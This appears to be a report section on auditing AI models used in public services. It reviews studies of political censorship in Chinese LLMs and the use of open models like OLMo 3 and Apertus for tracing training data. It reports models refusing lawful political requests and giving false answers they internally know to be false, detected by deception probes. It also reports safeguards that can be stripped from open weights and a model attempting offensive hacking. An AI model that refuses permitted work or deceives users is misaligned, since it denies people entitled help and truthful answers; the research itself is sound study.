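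Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, some of them proprietary, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the five others at most 2.8%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

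Differences between models could have many causes, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used the same design as a name-swapping test. They wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the word for the government. In English, the four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% set in a foreign country and 28.5% set in invented places. The four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but their rates were much lower, at 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3% respectively.

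Refusals alone are a poor measure. The Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. An auditor who tested only in English and counted only refusals would have missed much of this. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine open-weight models and found that in one family refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while answers moved closer to the government's line. Frank's first screen, with eight prompts per condition, seemed to show widespread bias against China-related questions. With 32 prompts, most of the effect disappeared, and only a few Chinese models still showed it.

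Public weights helped settle where the censorship happens. A company can censor with a filter on its own website, which wouldn't affect a public body that hosts its own copy of the model, or it can train the restriction into the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 censors answers even when it runs on someone else's computer. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that three other models flagged as harmful, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock reply favourable to China and openly refused 2.7%. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of censorship apart in a closed model. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty, because most of the models they studied were proprietary or ran on the developer's service.

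### Whether the censored models are lying

A false answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise represents the truth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Alibaba's Qwen3 models meet this condition. The team chose 90 questions on censored subjects that a Qwen3 model usually got wrong, and compared the answers with over 1,500 facts extracted from an uncensored model and checked by another. The models sometimes gave the correct facts when asked repeatedly, so they hadn't simply failed to learn them. When asked to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could. No technique the team tried made the models fully truthful.

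DeepSeek's reasoning provides similar evidence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. But DeepSeek's R1 model produced no reasoning before the stock replies that Naseh and colleagues collected, so an auditor can't rely on finding a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer.

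With the weights, an auditor can also use probes. *Telling FIBS* applied probes trained on other kinds of deception to censored answers from Qwen3.5 models. On the four larger models, the two best types flagged 86–100% of the deceptive answers and at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, two types caught every deceptive answer, while two others caught only 43% and 17%. High accuracy can also be misleading. Frank's probe, which used 48 prompts and thousands of activations, separated political questions from ordinary ones perfectly, but it did equally well when Frank shuffled the labels at random. Only a test on topics left out of its training showed that the probe had learned a real difference between the two kinds of question.

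### What the weights left unexplained

None of these audits established why the models censor. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predated the rules, refused least. They don't treat this as proof, because ChatGLM also came from a university. Liu and colleagues list other possible causes, including developers restricting more than the rules require as a precaution, safety training that unintentionally affected political answers, and the contents of the training data.

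Comparing versions of a model can help identify the source of a behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the version of Qwen2.5 from before post-training to reproduce the finished model's activations on harmless text. The match then held for most subjects and failed most clearly on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such failure. Post-training is therefore a likely source of Qwen's behavior on these questions, but the comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

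The training corpus could also contribute. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and searched public web data for such outlets, which supplied up to 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether Qwen's corpus has a similar share. To separate the possible causes, an auditor would need that corpus, the fine-tuning examples and the instructions to raters.

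A developer can also shape a model's politics openly. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda out of its model's training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains how and why. One reason was a propaganda network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. Because the paper discloses the filter, readers who think it removes too much can challenge its criteria.

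### What OLMo and Apertus make possible

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with almost every part listed in the first table. For the version with 7 billion weights, the institute published 4 terabytes of pretraining text, 180 gigabytes of higher-quality text for the last tenth of pretraining, 3 gigabytes of fine-tuning examples and 810 megabytes of preference pairs. It also published the model after each stage.

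A Swiss consortium of two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus and released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Mozilla notes that the consortium published the model's weights, data and training code. The release also includes intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that assemble the corpus from public datasets. The consortium removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if a crawl had lawfully collected those pages before the opt-out.

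Suppose the benefits agency had built its chatbot on OLMo 3, and the chatbot told Fatima Hussain that no backdating was possible. An auditor could run the answer through OLMoTrace, the institute's tool for matching an answer's wording to the training data, and read the documents it returned. They could then use a full-text search to count how often the corpus contained the claim, and look for similar answers among the fine-tuning examples. They could also put Hussain's question to each saved version of the model to see when the error first appeared. The auditor could do all this without contacting the institute, whereas every step would need the developer's help if the model were proprietary.

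Researchers have used the same material to study bias. The comparison of more than 780 saved model versions, which found that stereotypes form early in training, relied partly on OLMo. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined political leanings in three models with published corpora. OLMo 3 was the only one for which the researchers had both the post-training data and the model at each stage.

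The team drew a random sample from each dataset and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main OLMo 3 corpus, 3.84% of about 474,000 documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Fewer of the fine-tuning examples were political, but the imbalance was greater, with 2.27% leaning left and 0.36% leaning right. The true skew may be larger, because the labelling missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones in a check on news articles.

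They then asked the models about 239 policy statements, each 2,160 times in varied wording, and compared the answers with the positions in the training data. Across eight policy issues, the correlation between them was 0.88. Most of the models already expressed these positions before post-training. Eight issues is a small number, and the correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers. Proving that would require retraining the models without those documents. Still, an agency judging a vendor's claim of political neutrality would learn more from such a study than from a model card.

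GOV.UK Chat, Assist and the Home Office's asylum tools all run on proprietary models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so auditors cannot trace their answers with the most thorough methods, which are available only for open models.

### Whether an open model makes an auditable service

A public audit of a model applies only to the version that the auditors tested. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, a company that builds customised models. CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China, but the new model did not inherit this behaviour. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't explain the result, but anyone who had relied on an audit of DeepSeek's model to judge the new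 one would have been wrong.

Public weights make a modified copy easy to detect. If the agency hosts the model, an auditor can hash its weight files and compare the result with the hash of the public release. If a supplier hosts it, the auditor can run the public copy alongside the service and use one of the statistical tests for substitution. Neither check covers the system prompt or the retrieved documents, so an agency could run Apertus, publish nothing about its own settings and leave claimants unable to find out why they got a wrong answer.

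Few auditors could afford to retrain a model without particular documents to test their effect. Training takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens, that is 2.5 × 10²³. A modern processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 175,000 hours, which would cost some $440,000 at $2.50 an hour. The larger Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would cost about $11 million. One run may not be enough either, because chance alone can change a model's bias scores. For most audits, full openness therefore means being able to read the data and to retrain much smaller models.

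Publishing the data also puts people's privacy at risk. A web corpus contains names, addresses and accounts of illness that people may since have deleted from the original sites, and a searchable public copy makes them easier to find. A benefits agency couldn't publish claimants' conversations just because a vendor had used them for fine-tuning. Copyright is another obstacle. The Pile, which was used to train Pythia, an early open model, included nearly 200,000 pirated books until a Danish rights group had them taken down in 2023.

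That removal was fair to the authors, but later researchers can't easily obtain the original corpus. Scripts for rebuilding a corpus have a similar weakness, because pages or whole datasets may be gone a year later. A developer could keep a sealed copy for accredited auditors and publish its hash, so that the auditors could confirm the copy was the original. This would be less open than a public download, but it would protect privacy better and probably last longer.

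### Misuse and security

The main argument against publishing weights is that anyone can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if these resist hostile prompts well. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. The safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

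Closed models are better at carrying out cyberattacks, and the best of them completed the same simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts. But their developers can block requests, close accounts and fix safeguards after release. Supporters of openness reply that defenders and auditors can inspect public models too, and that secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on how dangerous the model is.

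Most of the danger in open release comes from the weights of very capable models, whereas much of what an auditor of public services needs to explain discrimination is in the corpus, filter rules and fine-tuning examples. A developer could publish its filter code and a list of training stages while keeping the weights private. Rivals might benefit from that information, but it wouldn't give an attacker a working model.

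### How far open models lag behind

A public body that chooses an open-weight model gives up some capability, though less than it once did. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A proprietary model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

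Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

A lag of three to eight months is unlikely to matter much for a chatbot that looks up benefit rules in an official database. The choice is harder for a body that also wants public training data, because all these figures describe models with public weights, and the companies that make the leading ones keep their data private. The comparisons did not measure the lag for fully open models, which is probably much longer because the groups that build them have far less computing power.
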